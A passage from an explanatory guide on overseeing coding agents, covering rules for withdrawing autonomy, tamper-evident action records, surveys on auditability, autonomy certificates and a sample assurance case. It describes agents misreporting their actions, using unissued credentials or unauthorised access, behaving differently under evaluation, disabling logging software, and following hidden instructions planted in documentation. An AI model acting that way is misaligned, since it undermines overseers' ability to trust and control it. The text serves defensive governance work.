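| Lower tolerance for risk | Recalculate how many clean trials the decision needs |

Repeating the tests need not take months. The shop can save the requests from earlier stages and run them through a new model overnight, adding fresh ones so that nobody tunes the agent to a fixed set. It should also pin the model version, if the vendor allows it, so that the model cannot change unnoticed. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, reruns old sessions this way and automatically demotes an agent if an upgrade pushes a measure past its limit.

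Autonomy should also fall when the agent's behaviour changes for no known reason. The six agencies' advice on monitoring suggests several signs:

- The agent pursues a goal that differs from the one the organisation approved.
- Its account of what it did disagrees with the system's logs.
- It calls unusual tools or uses far more resources than before.
- Enforcement points or reviewers refuse its actions more often.
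- Its work gets worse, which may mean that someone has compromised it.

The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If an agent tries even once to use a credential that nobody issued to it, its unattended work should end immediately. A slow rise in refusals could instead return one type of task to supervision while somebody investigates. Such near misses are more common than harm, so they usually give an earlier warning.

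The shop should make the agent's autonomy easier to withdraw than to grant. Any engineer on call should be able to return the agent to supervision, but only the head of product should be able to restore its autonomy. An unnecessary withdrawal wastes some staff time, whereas a late one could leave a harmful agent running all weekend.

### The record of one action

An investigator can learn why an agent did something only if a separate system recorded it. If the agent corrects an address on the shop's refunds page, for example, an auditor needs five facts about that correction.

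| Question | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A named developer, in issue 812 | The sign-in service |
| Which identity acted? | The coding agent, run 5521, with its model and prompt versions | The service that issued its credential |
| Under what rule? | Version 7 of the documentation rule | The enforcement point |
| Who or what approved it? | No person; a script checked the folder, file type and daily cap | The script |
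| What changed? | Two lines of the refunds page, with the old text | The code host |

Every entry comes from a source other than the agent's own account. The six agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and they recommend independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with system logs. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the record should show each grant of permission and when it expires. It should also include refused actions, which are among the warning signs. The agencies warn that complete logs of an agent's reasoning can be huge and repetitive, so a short record with a link to the full session is easier to use.

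Taneja and Weber describe a way to detect tampering. Each receipt for an action contains a digest (a short code calculated from its contents), the digest of the previous receipt, and a signature made with a key that the operator holds. If someone edits an old receipt, the digests no longer match. But an agent with a command line on the same machine might switch off the software that writes the receipts. The shop should therefore compare the receipts with the code host's history to find changes without a receipt.

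Changes to the agent's level of autonomy need to be recorded as well. In *The Agentic Company OS*, the level for each skill is kept in a file in the repository, so every change leaves a commit. No agent can write to that field. An auditor can then check whether the agent was allowed to act alone on the day of the correction.

Many organisations would struggle to fill in the identity entry. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* describes a January 2026 survey with 228 responses. Aembit, which sells identity controls, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

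### How many organisations can audit their agents

Illumio published a larger survey in October 2026, covering 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. According to Zorz, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 21% of the organisations have loosened approval requirements without being able to see and audit every agent action.

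When the survey asked more generally about visibility into how AI reaches data and systems, 84% said they had it. An organisation that relied on that answer might not discover the gap until after an incident. Incidents are not rare. Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026) reports that 24% of respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year, and that 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision.

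Illumio sells products that limit which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if customers worry about agents' access. An organisation could also count towards the 70% after moving just one minor decision to an agent, so the figure doesn't show that these organisations have dropped approval altogether. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a different survey, of IT operations, which found that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without a person's approval. A company could easily belong to both the 70% and the 77%.

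Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations often plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." This is a good reason to start with narrow permissions and require people to justify each extension.

### Autonomy certificates

An organisation that buys an agent may want someone other than the vendor to vouch for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates that would state the highest of the paper's five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, with an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would run private tests, then issue or refuse the certificate. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, although a minor update might get a faster review.

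To find an agent's level, the essay suggests an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with more help each round until it reaches that rate. Its level depends on how much help it needed. Assigning the lowest level could take five rounds, so the essay suggests starting from a best guess.

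This method partly measures competence. If two agents never ask for help, the one that does every task well gets the highest level, while the one that does the tasks badly gets a lower level because it needed help to succeed. The second agent acts just as independently and is probably more dangerous. The test therefore also needs to measure what the agent does when nobody intervenes.

Testing also can't prove that an agent will never exceed its level. The 3/n bound applies to the outside body's trials as well, and agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The certificate would be more reliable if an enforcement point held the agent to its level.

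Even an accurate certificate would leave out most of what the shop needs to know, because it limits autonomy but not access, and the outside body would test the agent without the shop's credentials, caches and pipelines. It could still help the shop compare products or decide which tests to run first. Frequent updates might make the certificate expensive to maintain, and nobody has shown how quickly an outside body could renew it.

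### An assurance case for the documentation agent

The shop can write its own assurance case for unattended corrections. The figures below are invented.

The claim is that the agent can publish documentation corrections unattended but cannot change the running shop, and that, on average, no more than about one of the 100 corrections the shop expects each month will be harmful.

| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
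|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the running shop | It has no permission to merge. A script merges only plain-text files in one folder, which the release job ignores. The script refused all 40 attempted bypasses | Nobody may have thought of the bypass that works |
| Harmful corrections are rare | Two people separately checked 300 supervised corrections from different requests and found none harmful, which gives a bound of 1% | Both people may have missed the same problem, and an attacker could write something new |
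| One bad day does limited damage | The script allows ten merges a day, and staff restored an earlier version in four minutes | A reader may already have followed a bad instruction |
| Staff will notice and stop the agent | Staff found a planted error within a day, and the agent made no changes after the stop took effect | Detection may be slower at weekends |

The first argument depends least on the agent's behaviour, because the script would block a change to the checkout code whichever model wrote it. The second is the weakest, because it relies on 300 trials and would fail if an outsider found wording that reliably misleads the agent.

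Writing the case also exposes an easily overlooked risk. Other agents read the documentation, so a hidden instruction on one page could reach an agent with more access. The shop should keep files that instruct agents out of the permitted folder, and record in its inventory that this agent can write the documentation and others can read it. Some doubt remains even then, because an agent may follow instructions it finds on an ordinary page.

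The head of product can reasonably accept this case because the most likely failure is a wrong sentence that staff can correct in minutes. The same evidence would not justify unattended changes to the checkout, where a 1% bound would permit one harmful change in a hundred. The approval should name the model, prompt, tools and folder it covers, and expire after 90 days, or sooner if any of them changes.
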